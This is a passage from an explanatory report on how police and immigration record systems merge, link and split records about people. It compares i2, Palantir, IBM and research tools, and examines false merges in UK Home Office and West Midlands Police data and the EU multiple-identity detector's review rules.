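- **Merge.** The analyst picks the entity to keep, selects the ones to fold into it and clicks "Merge". They can leave out any members of the set that look wrong. The remaining entity gets a card for each one it absorbed.
- **Link.** The analyst copies the proposed match onto the chart as a line labelled "Match", with its score. The two entities stay separate.
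- **Exclude.** The label changes to "Does Not Match", and the program leaves that pair out of later searches.

An analyst can link two entities to put off deciding whether to merge them. A support page from IBM, which owned the program at the time, gives the example of Jack York and Jack Yorke, who match at level 6. The analyst links them, continues importing data, and later finds the pair again with a search called "Previously Linked Matches". The link remains even if the analyst saves and closes the chart in the meantime. The analyst eventually merges the two, and the merged entity's cards hold the information about both.

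Excluding a pair is just as useful, because without it the analyst would have to reject the father and son again after every search. The manual describes the exclusion as a label on the chart but does not specify whether a colleague who starts a new chart with the same two records would see it.

A merge can lose information, for example when two entities come from the same database and that database cannot attach more than one of its record numbers to a chart entity. The program adds "Clash" to the name of the set but still lets the analyst merge it, and i2 Group warns that "vital information might be lost".

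Newer versions can also combine records from a shared database called the Information Store, where the program distinguishes merging from uniting. In a merge, the chosen record keeps its identifier and security level. The program copies in the other records' properties, notes and source references and discards duplicates. i2 Group's *Resolving matched entity records* warns that this can move information to a record with a lower security classification. An informant's report about the burglar could then end up on a record that many more officers can open. If a merge exceeds the limits on how many notes and source references a record can hold, the program displays a message. i2 Group advises users worried about losing data to undo the merge and tidy the records before trying again.

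Uniting keeps every record intact behind a single dot on the chart. It is the only option for two records that are both already in the Information Store. When the analyst uploads the united records, the store keeps them separate, with "no indication in the store that the unite occurred". A colleague who opens the saved chart sees one Samuel Steele, but a colleague who searches the store finds two. Only people who use that chart are misled by a mistaken unite or helped by a correct one.

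### Undoing a merge

Separating two records is easy if nobody has added anything since the merge. But officers keep working, and the merged Steele record gains sightings, phone numbers and associates that were in neither original. Palantir's Gotham handles this by storing the new information separately.

Palantir's *Object resolution basics* explains the method with numbered objects, Palantir's term for entities in the database. With the Steeles in their place, it works like this:

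1. An analyst merges the burglar's record, 111, with the witness's record, 222. Users now see one man, who keeps the number 111. Each original record keeps its own history and still receives its own updates.
2. The software also creates a new key, 333, which Palantir calls the "winner". Anything that officers write directly to the merged man goes under this key and not under 111 or 222.
3. The analyst adds a third record, 444. The software creates another winner key, 555, for information written from then on. It lists 222, 333 and 444 as parts of the merged man.
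4. The analyst discovers the mistake and removes 222. The witness becomes a separate person again, with his history intact. The burglar keeps 333, 444 and 555.

The last step matters most for the witness. Suppose that, while only the first two records were joined, an officer noted that Steele was driving a blue van. The software stored the note under 333, which stays with the burglar after the split in Palantir's example. Palantir says users can later assign such information to any of the original records, but its documentation doesn't make clear how. Palantir's *Unresolve objects*, which describes the command that other programs use to request a split, has a field for the records to remove but none for dividing up what officers wrote in the meantime. The command is still in preview, so Palantir may change or withdraw it. Gotham's own screens may offer more, but the winner key shows only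 that someone added the note after the merge, so somebody would have to ask the officer whose van it was.

A wrong merge can also lead to others. D-Dupe, a research tool from the University of Maryland, helps users find duplicate names in a network, such as authors who appear under several spellings. Once a user merges two authors, their co-authors have more in common and look more like duplicates. Bilgic, Licamele and colleagues wrote in *D-Dupe* (2006) that their first version had no undo function because of this chaining.

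The second version added a way to undo a merge. *Interactive Entity Resolution in Relational Data* (Kang, Getoor and colleagues, 2008) describes a design in which each merge creates a new entity and attaches the old ones to it as "children". A user can open any entity's history, see which merges produced it and in what order, and split off one child without changing the other decisions. This is convenient when the other decisions were right. But if merging the two Steeles made two of their associates look like one man, and the analyst merged those as well, splitting the Steeles leaves the second merge in place. The analyst has to search the history to find it.

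### Merging and splitting without an analyst

An analyst's decisions can become rules that run without the analyst. *Resolving Database Entity Information* (McGrew and Cohen, 2014), a patent application assigned to Palantir, describes a process in which the user first selects some imported records and chooses which details must match and how closely. The program sorts the matches by which details agreed, and the user checks them before making them final. If too few details agree, the user can create a new entity instead.

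The user can then save those choices under a name and apply them to later imports. In one version, they select items on a chart and click once, and the program matches and merges them using the saved rules. This design comes from a patent application, so the company may not have sold it, but it shows how review can disappear gradually. Even if the analyst checked the first batch carefully and the resulting rules are good, the next batch could contain a father and son whom the rules wrongly merge.

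IBM's Identity Insight merges records automatically as they arrive. IBM built it to detect fraud and other threats in any industry, not specifically for police forces. For each new record, the program lists existing entities that share some details with it and applies a series of rules to each one in turn. According to IBM's *Resolve*, the organisation using the program sets these rules and their thresholds. As soon as the score for one rule is high enough, the program merges the record into that entity. If no rule succeeds for any candidate, it creates a new entity. After a merge, the program compares the enlarged entity with the rest of the database, which may lead it to merge again.

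The program can also split an entity when new data contradict an earlier merge. IBM's *Unresolve* gives the example of a father and son. The program has merged a record for Will Smith with one for William Smith Sr. because they share an address and a phone number. Later a record arrives for Will Smith Jr., with a credit card number and the same email address as the first record. The program then splits the merged entity into two people and checks whether any other records now belong with the son. It can move the right details because it records the source of each one.

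This is faster than waiting for an analyst to notice a mistake, and it corrects errors that no analyst would have looked for. But the correction depends on the right record arriving. If the son had never supplied a card number and called himself Junior, the program would still treat him and his father as one person. IBM also does not explain whether the program rechecks other records that were merged with the father's only because the son's details were there.

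In this arrangement, the analyst's work begins after the merge. IBM (2016) describes "role alerts", which the program sends when it finds a suspicious combination of roles, such as an employee who is also a supplier. A police force could define "wanted" and "witness" as roles and request an alert for anyone who has both. The false merge of the two Steeles would produce an alert that a wanted man had given a witness statement. An analyst could investigate the alert and discover the mistake, but the alert would present the merge as fact.

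### Changing how the program scores

Rejecting a proposal removes one bad match. An analyst who keeps seeing the same kind of bad match may prefer to change the scoring, which affects every pair.

D-Dupe lets users do this directly. They choose which details to compare, how to measure the similarity of each one, and how much weight it gets. They also decide how much the people around each entity should count. Kang and colleagues combine the two with the formula

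similarity = (1 − α) × attribute similarity + α × relational similarity,

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Attribute similarity is the weighted total for details such as name and affiliation. One way to measure relational similarity is to divide the number of neighbours that two entities share by the total number of neighbours they have between them.

Suppose the two Steeles have identical names but completely different birth dates. If the analyst gives the two details equal weight, the pair's attribute similarity is 0.5. If they share six of their eight associates, their relational similarity is 0.75. With α at 0.2, the overall score is 0.55, but at 0.8 it rises to 0.70. D-Dupe can merge every pair above a chosen threshold at once, so with a threshold of 0.65, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 would be enough to merge the father and son. The same change might correctly join a burglar's record to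 one under his alias, which has a different name but the same friends. An analyst needs to see which other pairs a new setting would merge before relying on it.

Kang and colleagues tested the part of D-Dupe that displays a pair's shared and separate neighbours as a network. Twelve graduate students in computer science each judged 48 pairs of author names from two databases of research papers. They used the network view for half of the pairs and tables for the other half, and could search the web with either. They were significantly faster and more confident with the network view. They were also slightly more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. Success rates were above 90% overall, which left little room for improvement.

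The study was a weak test of false merges, because three quarters of the pairs were duplicates and each person saw only six pairs of different authors with each display. Kang and colleagues found that people tended to be more confident about pairs that more of them got right, and took this as a sign that the network view had not misled them. But the network view raised confidence without a measurable gain in accuracy, which would be a concern if analysts became quicker to merge two relatives with the same friends. The students' preferences were also an unreliable guide, since the one person who preferred the tables did much better with the network view and won a prize for the best performance with it.

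DRADIS, a tool for intelligence analysts, changes its scoring when analysts correct its groupings. *Human-machine interaction to disambiguate entities in unstructured text and structured datasets* (Hanratty, Llinas and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a compromise between charts drawn by hand and automatic matching that users cannot correct. It finds names in documents and databases, groups the mentions that seem to refer to one person, and shows the source of each mention and relationship. Analysts split or merge the groups, and the program uses the results to adjust its model for later runs. This is easier for the analyst than choosing weights, and the designers expect it to make the system easier to trust. However, the program can interpret one correction in several ways. Splitting the Steeles might mean that birth dates should count for more, or that shared phones should count for less.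 If the analyst was wrong to split them, the program adjusts its model to fit the error.

Reconfiguring is also possible for links between crimes. Police analysts traditionally compare crimes in a spreadsheet, with a row for each crime and columns for details such as how the burglar got in. *Making Machine Intelligence Less Scary for Criminal Analysts* (Jentner, Sacha and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Concept Explorer, a tool from the EU-funded criminal intelligence analysis project VALCRI, extracts these details from written crime reports. It looks for sequences of words that appear in at least 5% of the crimes selected. "Window steal door", for instance, probably means that the burglar entered through a window and left through a door. The program then displays each crime as a dot, places similar crimes close together and colours them by group.

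In one demonstration, the user looks at burglaries in schools and raises the weight of "door" and "window". The program forms four groups: crimes with both words, crimes with only "door", crimes with only "window", and crimes with neither. The user then raises the weight of "rear" and asks for more groups, one of which contains only burglaries with all three words. Finally, the user tries other ways of arranging the dots to see whether the groups remain.

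That last check is important because the analyst is changing what counts as similar. An analyst who suspected Steele of both burglaries could keep raising the weight of "kitchen window" until the two crimes fell in the same group. The result would look like a finding, although the analyst had added nothing but suspicion. Groups that persist under different weights and methods are more convincing, but they still show only that the crimes are alike, not that one person committed them.

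The designers worked on the tool for two years, mostly with one police officer with long experience of analysis, and collected comments from several European forces. Early versions offered too many settings. One user told them, "Your clustering scares me to death!" The designers replaced technical names with plain ones, reduced several settings to a slider, and stopped the program from regrouping crimes every time a weight changed, because users could not follow what had happened. German investigators who tried the later version without training thought it looked very complex at first but would be useful for analysts who study crime patterns. These were opinions, and Jentner and colleagues did not test whether the groups contained crimes by the same offender. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes LATIS, a newer tool developed with Britain's National Crime Agency,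 which gives analysts a ranked list of crimes with probabilities and lets them inspect the evidence.

### What the products record and whom they alert

The table compares three commercial products and the second version of D-Dupe. "Unclear" means that the documentation does not show whether the product has the function.

| Function | i2 Analyst's Notebook | Palantir Gotham | IBM Identity Insight | D-Dupe 2.0 |
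|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer a decision | Yes, with a "Match" link | Unclear | Unclear; merges are automatic | Yes |
| Record a rejection | Yes, on the chart | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Show sources | Copies source references when merging records | Keeps separate histories; display unclear | Yes, for each detail | Shows earlier entities and their values |
| Keep the analyst's reason | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for relationships that an analyst adds | Keeps the order of merges; reasons unclear |
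| Undo a merge | Yes for records; time limit unclear | Yes | Yes, when new data contradict it | Yes |
| Alert people who used the merged record | Unclear | Unclear | Withdraws some alerts | Unclear |

The products record the software's reasons better than the analyst's. An i2 card shows why the program gave the Steeles their score, but the manual does not show where an analyst would write "custody photo checked, same man". Identity Insight has a field where an analyst who connects two people the program has not connected can explain why to colleagues. A similar field for merges would be at least as useful, since a later reader has more to work out.

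The software's explanation may not last either. Linkurious, which makes investigation software, documents a function that explains why a record joined an entity and why two entities stayed apart. The explanations come from a separate matching program, Senzing, and become unavailable if someone turns the matching off or clears its results. An analyst questioned about a merge a year later might then be unable to show what was on the screen. A log of every change to the weights, like the one the Concept Explorer keeps, would help. The Concept Explorer's users saw little value in the log at first, but the project's ethics and legal board thought it crucial for analysts who have to justify their decisions in court. Experts who looked at the log later agreed it would help explain decisions but wanted it to show the actual numbers.

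Telling people about a correction is the least developed function. By the time someone splits the merged Steele record, it may already appear on a watchlist, in a network chart and in a briefing for an arrest team. *Monitoring Entities in an Uncertain World* (Minton, Macskassy and colleagues, 2011) describes ENTEL, a system for US Air Force intelligence analysts, using the arms-trafficking case against Viktor Bout as an example. ENTEL deals with part of this problem by replacing entities' identification numbers whenever it merges or splits them. Any old number still in a chart then no longer refers to an entity.

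ENTEL's first design was meant to save other programs from having to update themselves after a merge or split. A program could look up any original record and get the entity it currently belonged to. This was enough for a list of bookmarks but not for a network chart, where each line has to lead to the right person. ENTEL therefore also supplies a list of merges and splits, which other programs can use to update themselves. After a split, the program that maintains the chart traces every line back to the record it came from. If the merged Steele's link to a dealer in stolen goods came from the burglary file, the program assigns the link to the father. This corrects the chart in the software, but copies printed before the split remain out of date.

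Palantir's patent application describes a way for users to subscribe to particular data and receive updates, which could include notice of a split. The documentation for Gotham's unresolve command mentions no such notice, only that the program requesting the split receives a list of the separated records.

When a split removes the basis for a role alert, Identity Insight withdraws the alert only if it is still pending, which usually means that no analyst has looked at it. Alerts that someone has already taken on or completed stay as they are. Their pages still show the data from when the program created the alert, and the current data are on a different page. An analyst who is already acting on the alert about Steele may therefore not learn that it was wrong.

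## What happens when records are merged and nobody is asked?

The best-documented British case of merging without review comes from immigration rather than policing. The Home Office's Person Centric Data Platform holds identity documents, visa applications and biometric data, which caseworkers and border officers view in a separate program called Atlas. The Home Office describes the platform as giving "a single view of individuals" in a strategy reproduced in Statewatch's *UK*.

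Sometimes the platform combined data from two or more people. The department seems to call a group of joined records an "identity island", which is much like a cluster in Splink. The minister then responsible described a "merged identity" as a single island with data from several people in *Immigration*, a written answer to Parliament (Pursglove, 2024). Pursglove denied that the platform had "misidentified" anyone, but the difference between merging and misidentifying would not matter to a person whose visa appears beside a stranger's photograph.

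### Warnings and the January 2024 change

The Home Office knew that its online system could show people the wrong immigration status at least 17 months before the change that made the problem notorious. In August 2022 the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, wrote to the department about three people who had logged in to prove their status and saw someone else's, or a mixture of their own and someone else's. Some had seen the correct details at first, and the Home Office seemed to have corrected the status more than once. That October the department admitted it knew of similar faults, according to Trendall (2022), in *Users report Home Office system providing wrong person's immigration details*. It said it fixed every reported fault "at the root cause". It had not told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, about any of them because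 it considered them too minor.

In January 2024 the department introduced a change it called Identity Document Linking. It has not published a technical description, so the best account comes from a leaked document summarised in *Innocent Man Barred from the UK After Home Office Mix-up* (2025), a report by the law firm Duncan Lewis on a case it won. The change was supposed to make the data more accurate for millions of people, but it harmed thousands because the data already contained errors.

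Suppose a clerk typed one applicant's passport number into another applicant's visa record. The mistake affects only one field while the two files stay separate, but if a program then links files that share a passport number, it will treat the two applicants as one person.

In a second answer in May 2024, Pursglove said the department had picked out "a small number of records" for staff to resolve by hand, and expected to correct most of them before the people concerned noticed. The department did not know how many people had contacted it about merges caused by the change.

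### Counting the errors

On 14 March 2024 the Guardian reported on leaked documents about the merged identities. According to Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software*, the Home Office had set up a special team and was using a tool to search the database for likely merges. Ministers gave Parliament different figures over the next two months.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
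|---|---|---|
| More than 76,000 | People affected | Leaked documents, in Biometric Update |
| More than 38,000 | Errors flagged by the tool, each affecting at least two people | Leaked documents, in Biometric Update |
| About 46,000 | "Records with an identity issue" | Pursglove |
| About 0.02% | Share of customer records affected | Pursglove |

The first two figures are probably the same count, since twice 38,000 is 76,000. The third is harder to interpret because the Home Office did not define an affected record. If each of the 46,000 was an island containing two people, the errors affected 92,000 people. If the department counted each person's record separately, the errors could have affected as few as 46,000.

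The percentage doesn't quite fit either. Biometric Update reports that there are 177 million people in the database. The ministers' 46,000 records would be 0.026% of that, and the tool's 38,000 errors would be 0.021%. Ministers may have paired a new count with an old percentage, or divided by a larger total.

Ministers stressed that more than 99.98% of records were unaffected, but 0.02% of 177 million is about 35,000. The total also includes old data from earlier systems, some of it presumably about people who visited Britain once and will never need the record again. People who live in Britain need theirs often, and the Administrative Court's *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026) lists what people can lose when their digital status is wrong, including the ability to work, open a bank account, rent a home, get free NHS care or hold a driving licence. The court nevertheless upheld the Home Office's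 policy of issuing the status only in electronic form (an eVisa), so people with a faulty record have no official card to show instead.

Risk also varies widely around the average. Merging poses little risk to a person with a rare name and no relatives in the database, but more to identical twins and to anyone whose name, birth date and nationality resemble a stranger's.

### The man mistaken for a deportee

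One such man, whom his lawyers call A, had applied to stay in Britain under the scheme for EU citizens and their families. His application was delayed for years. The Home Office told him this was due to concerns about criminal charges, so he sent proof that he had no criminal record and assumed the matter was settled. Later, as he was returning from a short holiday with his mother, staff removed him from the plane and told him that he was subject to a deportation order because of his extensive criminal record.

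The Home Office at first accepted that it had probably confused A's file with that of another man with a similar name, birth date and nationality, and advised him to wait while it separated them. It later wrote that there had been no error and that A was the deported man using a false identity. It based this partly on a photograph in the deported man's file. A's lawyers have not explained whose face was in the photograph or how it got there. If the merge had put A's own picture in the other man's file, the match would have shown only that the files had been merged.

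A's clean record was now little help, because a deportee living under a false name might well have one. He had to show that he and the deportee were different people, but he knew almost nothing about the other man. The deportee really had used false identities, which made the Home Office's theory more plausible. A's lawyers collected documents from throughout his life. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025), the decisive evidence was that A was studying at university and going to the gym and his local shops at times when the deportee was in prison or immigration detention.

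A tribunal judge found "a compelling prima facie case" that they were different people. The Home Office then conceded, after missing the deadline to respond to A's claim. He had been shut out of the country for nearly seven months and is seeking damages.

Duncan Lewis believes the new database probably caused the confusion, and says the Home Office had received warnings that it might. The cause was still under investigation when the firm published its account in March 2025. The firm was acting for A, but the Home Office accepted that an error had joined the files. The January 2024 change may not be the whole explanation, because if the criminal charges that held up A's application belonged to the deportee, someone could have confused the two men well before then.

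### The inquiry and the repairs

By August 2023 the Home Office had told the ICO about a data breach involving the immigration database. The ICO opened an investigation on 31 August 2023 and closed it on 16 April 2024 with "no further action", according to its reply to a freedom of information request (ICO, 2024). The investigation's scope included the cause, the number of people affected and any harm to them, but the ICO has no plans to publish its findings.

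The day before the inquiry closed, a Home Office minister told the House of Lords that staff had resolved just over 13,000 of the 46,000 records (reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems*, 2024). About 33,000 therefore still needed work when the regulator stopped investigating. Pursglove had given the same two numbers three weeks earlier and gave them again in May, so either the repairs had stalled or ministers were repeating an old count.

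By March 2026 the problem seemed much smaller. A minister told MPs in a letter that the database held more than 220 million identity records and that under 0.004% of them might be mixed, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Minister for Migration & Citizenship* (2026). That is at most about 8,800 records, roughly four fifths fewer than in 2024 if the department was counting the same thing. The minister attributed mixed identities mainly to human error and to people with similar biometrics, which suggests that software alone did not make all the false merges.

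Dan Hobbs, the Home Office's director general for migration and borders, told MPs that the department had corrected an early eVisa fault that showed people the wrong photograph. Asked about other problems, including people who could not access their own visas, he replied, "I cannot say that they have all been resolved", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

Five months later Nidia Webb, who had lived in Britain for eight years, could not board her flight home from Spain because the eVisa system had linked her status to her identical twin's details. She said the Home Office had told her this was a known fault affecting some twins, and the department did not dispute her account. VisasNews' *Woman stranded in Spain after UK eVisa mixes her up with twin* reports that the email confirming the fix went to her sister.

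Nobody outside the Home Office can tell how often this still happens. The department corrected 64,778 eVisa errors between September 2025 and May 2026, according to the3million's *eVisa Problems* (2026), but that total includes every kind of mistake reported through one online form and does not count merges separately. In July 2026 a coalition of 20 campaign groups and individuals complained to MPs that the ICO had not yet acted on eVisa failures, including what they call "data entanglement". In their letter, Open Rights Group's *Data Security Inquiry and eVisa* (2026), they ask for an inquiry into the ICO.

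### Two people in West Midlands Police records

From at least January 2020, West Midlands Police repeatedly confused two people who shared a name and birth date, and joined their records. One was a victim of crime and the other both a victim and a suspect. The ICO's *Reprimand* (2024) describes how officers with serious domestic violence concerns about one of them went to the other's address and to the wrong child's school. In July 2022 the force sent one of them a letter meant for the other, which disclosed that the intended recipient had been assaulted.

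Staff kept separating the records and added notes warning colleagues that there were two people, but the force merged the records again after launching a new computer system in April 2021, and again after launching another in January 2022. It could unmerge them on one of the systems but not the other, because nobody had realised during testing that staff would need a tool to separate records by hand.

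The force attributed one of the merges to the launch of a new system. Staff probably made some of the other links themselves, since the force responded in part with a campaign telling them to "Think before you link", so the case is only partly an example of silent merging. It also shows that a correction achieves little if it isn't carried over to the next system. A label recording that two people do not match, like the one in Analyst's Notebook, would have had to be carried over through two changes of software.

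Different people share a name and birth date more often than you might expect. If every name were as common as Samuel Steele's in the invented search, about 10,000 people in a database of a million would share a full name and birth date with someone else. Most names are rarer than that, but a large force can expect to hold records on some such pairs.

The ICO could not establish how much damage the merges had done because the force had kept poor records of the incidents. Officers may have gone to the wrong home or school on at least four dates, but the true number is unknown. By January 2024 the force had told the ICO about its repairs, and the ICO regarded its recommendation to distinguish the two people's records as complete.

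### How the error spreads

A false merge spreads most obviously through programs that read the merged record. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* explains that the eVisa system works out a person's status afresh each time by searching dozens of databases. An employer, a landlord and an airline may all receive the same wrong answer, and because none of them can see that it came from a false merge, the matching answers look like confirmation.

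A mistaken merge can also add evidence that seems to confirm it. The Corruption and Crime Commission's *Report on the Dangers of Wrongful Identification in Custody* (2025) describes how police in Western Australia arrested Marc Smith on a warrant for Mark Smith. The officers made no adequate attempt to confirm who he was and held him overnight without a legal basis. Several months later he went to a police station for help, and police arrested him again on the same warrant. By then Mark Smith's profile included the photograph of Marc taken at the first arrest, so an officer who compared him with the picture on file would have found a match.

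Human carelessness, not software, caused the first of those arrests, but merged records can cause errors in later checks in the same way. In December 2024 a Russian woman living in London found a Canadian woman's passport and contact details combined with her own in her eVisa. When she went to give her fingerprints and photograph, officials turned her away because the system showed that she had already done so. She later had trouble re-entering Britain at Heathrow, where border staff told her details of the Canadian's immigration history even though she tried to explain the mistake. Bancroft reports in *Canadian citizen's personal details shared with Russian woman* that the Canadian learned of the merge only because the Russian woman used the details in the eVisa to contact her.

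Errors also spread between agencies. Roland Balewski, a Polish groundsman, waited about two years for settled status because the Police National Computer still listed a 1999 fraud case as pending, years after a British court had dealt with it. His record was out of date, not merged, but a false merge could spread in the same way. The Home Office told Balewski to ask the police when they would update their records, and according to The Independent's *Europeans deprived of UK immigration status*, his solicitor had to work out which police department to approach. West Midlands Police gave one of the two people a letter to help with similar mix-ups at other organisations, so they seem to have expected their own error to turn up elsewhere.

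### Why the person affected often notices first

A caseworker who opens a file that combines two people's records sees one person with a long history. If the two people share a name and birth date, little in the file looks wrong. The person it supposedly describes can spot the error immediately, because they know they have never been to prison or applied for a visa from Canada.

Publicity exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because newspapers hear from people stranded at airports but not from those whose records the Home Office repaired before they noticed. People also can't spot an error unless they can see the record or at least learn why a decision went against them. Hussen Mohamed applied for settled status in 2019 and rang repeatedly to ask about the delay, but officials told him only that he was in the backlog. When The Independent asked the Home Office press office, it emerged that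 the department had mistaken him for his twin brother, a convicted murderer. People cannot log in to a police intelligence database, as they can to an eVisa account, to check whether their record lists someone else's associates.

Noticing the error doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The insurer Prudential merged the accounts of two customers with the same name and birth date in 2007, and thousands of pounds went to the wrong person. Both customers complained several times, but the company did nothing until 2010, according to ITPro's *ICO hands Prudential £50,000 data mismanagement fine*. Prudential could have checked the customers' addresses, which were different. A person whose record is wrongly merged with a criminal's is also harder to believe, because a criminal who had been caught would also say that the police had the wrong man.

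### What separating the records leaves behind

Unmerging restores the data, but it can't undo what people have already done with it. The Home Office eventually separated A's record from the deportee's, but A had still lost seven months. Webb had to buy another plane ticket. The person who received the West Midlands letter still knows about the assault.

Some decisions can be reversed if someone knows about them. To reverse them, an agency would need to list everyone who had read or received the merged record, find out what they decided as a result, and contact them. West Midlands Police could identify the employees involved in only one of the incidents. A refused job application or a lost tenancy is even harder to trace, because the employer or landlord made the decision and may never have told the Home Office.

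### The case for merging automatically

Even so, a large agency cannot have a person approve every join. If each check took five minutes, checking the immigration database's 220 million records once would occupy about 11,500 people for a year. Even limited reviews are expensive. In 2022 the Home Office spent £1.5m on almost 50 contractors to sort out missing or duplicated entries by hand in Atlas and its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country's troubled immigration IT systems*.

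Leaving records apart until someone has time to look at them also hurts people. In 2026 a woman who had undergone major surgery abroad could not return to her home in Britain because the Home Office's process for linking passports had failed, the3million told Computer Weekly. The deportee in A's case is another argument for merging. He had a history of false identities, and a database that never joined records under different names would let a man like him start a clean record under each new name. For the police, a missed merge could leave a woman's latest call for help unconnected to three earlier reports of violence by the same partner.

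According to the leaked description, the document-linking change helped millions of people and harmed thousands, which might mean a thousand helped for each one harmed. At that ratio, the change was worthwhile under the cost rule for thresholds unless a false merge is about a thousand times as bad as the error it replaces. If the typical benefit was a corrected passport number and the typical harm was as serious as A's, the change may well not have been worthwhile. Most of the harm was probably milder than A's, but the Home Office has published nothing that would show whether the benefits outweighed it.

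Automatic merging is easiest to defend when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The most dangerous merges attach a deportation order, a warrant or a conviction to someone who had none. Software can detect these merges before making them, so it could send them to a person and make the rest automatically. At five minutes each, checking one record in a hundred would take about 115 people a year, which a government department could afford. Such a rule might have stopped A's file from being joined to the deportee's, if the reviewer had looked beyond the photograph. The official who reconsidered A's case after he complained could have looked beyond it too, but still concluded that he was the deportee.

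## What do the rules require of the person who confirms a link?

The official who decided that A was the deportee had to judge whether two files described the same man. The European Union has written rules for that kind of judgement to accompany the multiple-identity detector, a program that compares people's files across six EU databases. These hold border crossings, visas, travel authorisations, asylum claims, the convictions of non-EU citizens, and alerts from police and immigration authorities. The detector records links between files and does not merge them. Some links cause a shared identity repository to keep the linked details in one file, but according to the European Commission's *Interoperability* (2026), the repository still separates the records by the database they belong to.

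The detector is not yet part of everyday border work, so there are no results on how well its reviewers do. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the databases, set 12 June 2026 as the start date for the search portal and the identity repository, and expects the whole framework to be working by 2027. The Council of the EU's *Implementation of interoperability* (2025) left the detector's launch to plans for after 2026, and eu-LISA's programme for 2026–2028 schedules the detector's connection to the border-crossing database for 2027.

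### Four colours of link

Two nearly identical regulations from 2019 set the rules. Regulation 2019/817 covers borders and visas, and Regulation 2019/818 covers police, asylum and migration. Under their chapter *Multiple-identity detector*, the program runs whenever an official creates or updates a file. It searches the other databases for the same fingerprints or face, then for the same personal details, then for the same passport. It never compares two files within one database, so it will not find a person who appears there twice.

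If the program finds a match, it gives the link a colour.

| Link | Who sets it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | The program, or a person after a check | One person, with a legitimate reason for any differences |
| Yellow | The program | The files conflict and a person has to check them |
| Green | A person | Two different people |
| Red | A person | One person with an unjustified second identity, or two people, one of whom is misusing the other's identity or passport |

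The detector sets a white link by itself in two main situations: when the files share fingerprints or a face and the personal details are the same or similar, or when they share a passport and have the same or similar details, and at least one database has no fingerprints or photograph to compare. Yellow links cover contradictions, such as one set of fingerprints under two unrelated names, or one name and birth date with two sets of fingerprints. A scoring program like Splink sends people the pairs with middling scores, whereas the detector sends them pairs in which one kind of evidence suggests a match and another suggests the opposite.

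### One pair of files

Suppose Spain has issued an arrest alert for Yurii Melnyk, a Ukrainian man born on 5 March 1979. A Polish border guard then registers a Ukrainian traveller as Iurii Melnyk, born on 3 May 1979.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/332* (2023) lists how names and birth dates can differ and still count as similar. Names can differ by one added, missing or changed character, two swapped letters, a known transliteration from another alphabet, or a hyphen. Birth dates can differ by one character, a swapped day and month, or a conversion between calendars. In these two files, "Yurii" and "Iurii" are Latin spellings of the same Ukrainian name, the birth dates have the day and month swapped, and sex and nationality are identical. The regulation doesn't specify how the categories combine, but on the natural reading the files have similar details.

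What happens next depends mostly on the fingerprints:

- **The fingerprints match.** The program sets a white link and asks nobody.
- **The fingerprints match, but the traveller's file gives his birth date as 12 August 1986.** The dates are no longer similar, so the link is yellow. A reviewer turns it white if there is a legitimate explanation and red if there isn't.
- **The fingerprints differ, but the names and birth dates are exactly the same.** The link is again yellow. A reviewer turns it green if two men happen to share those details, or red if one of them has taken the other's identity.
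- **The fingerprints differ, and the details are only similar, as in the original pair.** The regulation provides no colour for this pair unless the two files also share a passport.

The records of Samuel Steele, father and son, would fail the date test because 14 March 1979 and 14 May 1997 differ in three digits. They would fail even if the only difference were 1997 mistyped for 1979, because swapping two characters counts as similar in a name but not in a date.

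The one-character rule is also much looser for short names than for long ones. "Wang" and "Yang" count as similar, although both surnames are very common. That looseness matters little when the fingerprints match, but the travel authorisation system holds no fingerprints. Suppose a mother applies online for her twin daughters, Marina and Karina, and enters Karina's passport details on both forms. Marina's application would share a passport, a surname and a birth date with Karina's border file, and the first names would differ by one letter. The program would set a white link between two different people, much like the mix-up that stranded Nidia Webb in Spain.

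The rules do guard against a cruder error, in which a clerk types a stranger's passport details into someone's file. The names would usually be too different to count as similar, so the link would be yellow. A similar check might have caught some of the false merges that followed the Home Office's document-linking change.

### What happens to the traveller

After a white link, an officer who searches for the traveller receives all the linked files the officer has a right to see. In the first version of the Melnyk case, a search that found the border file would also return the Spanish alert. A green link shows the officer that the files belong to different people. West Midlands Police lacked this kind of lasting correction.

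More officers can see red links than any other kind. An officer needs access to both linked databases to see a white or green link, but access to any one of the six is enough to see that a red link exists and which databases it connects. But under the regulation, "no legal consequence" may follow from a red link alone. Officers have to base any action on the data behind it, such as the arrest alert. The rule wouldn't stop a guard from questioning someone for longer because the link is red.

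A reviewer who sets a red link must normally inform the person in writing and give them a reference number, the name of the responsible authority and the address of a website for requesting corrections. The authority can withhold this notice to protect security or an investigation. The same duty applies when a reviewer turns a yellow link white, but not when the program sets a white link. The program could therefore link Marina's and Karina's files without anyone reviewing the link or telling them about it.

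The alerts database has a category for a wanted person who uses "the identity of another real person", and the program searches those details too. A victim of this identity theft will match the thief's alert on name and birth date but not on fingerprints, so the link will be yellow. A reviewer who correctly concludes that they are two people must choose between green, for sharing the details innocently, and red, for sharing them "in an unjustified manner". Red describes the theft accurately, but it also puts a warning on the victim's file.

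### What the reviewer has to do

The official who created or updated the file usually checks the link. This may be a border guard, a visa officer or someone in a travel authorisation unit. They must assess each link separately and "without delay", and take account of any links that already exist. Considering existing links is sensible when they are right, but a wrong one becomes part of the evidence for the next decision.

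Border authorities also have to begin the check in the traveller's presence and let them explain. At the border, they should finish within 12 hours where possible. Such a conversation would have helped A, who could have said at once where he studied and which gym he used. But the duty applies only when a border authority is responsible for the link. If the link leads to an alert for someone wanted for arrest, the country that issued the alert decides through its SIRENE bureau, the national office that handles alerts. Melnyk's link would go to Madrid, where a mistake could lead to his detention, but the article on manual checks gives him no right to be heard there.

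A Belgian proposal to the Council of the EU (2025) suggested that Frontex, the EU's border agency, could help manage yellow links. eu-LISA is also developing a central system to help officials resolve them.

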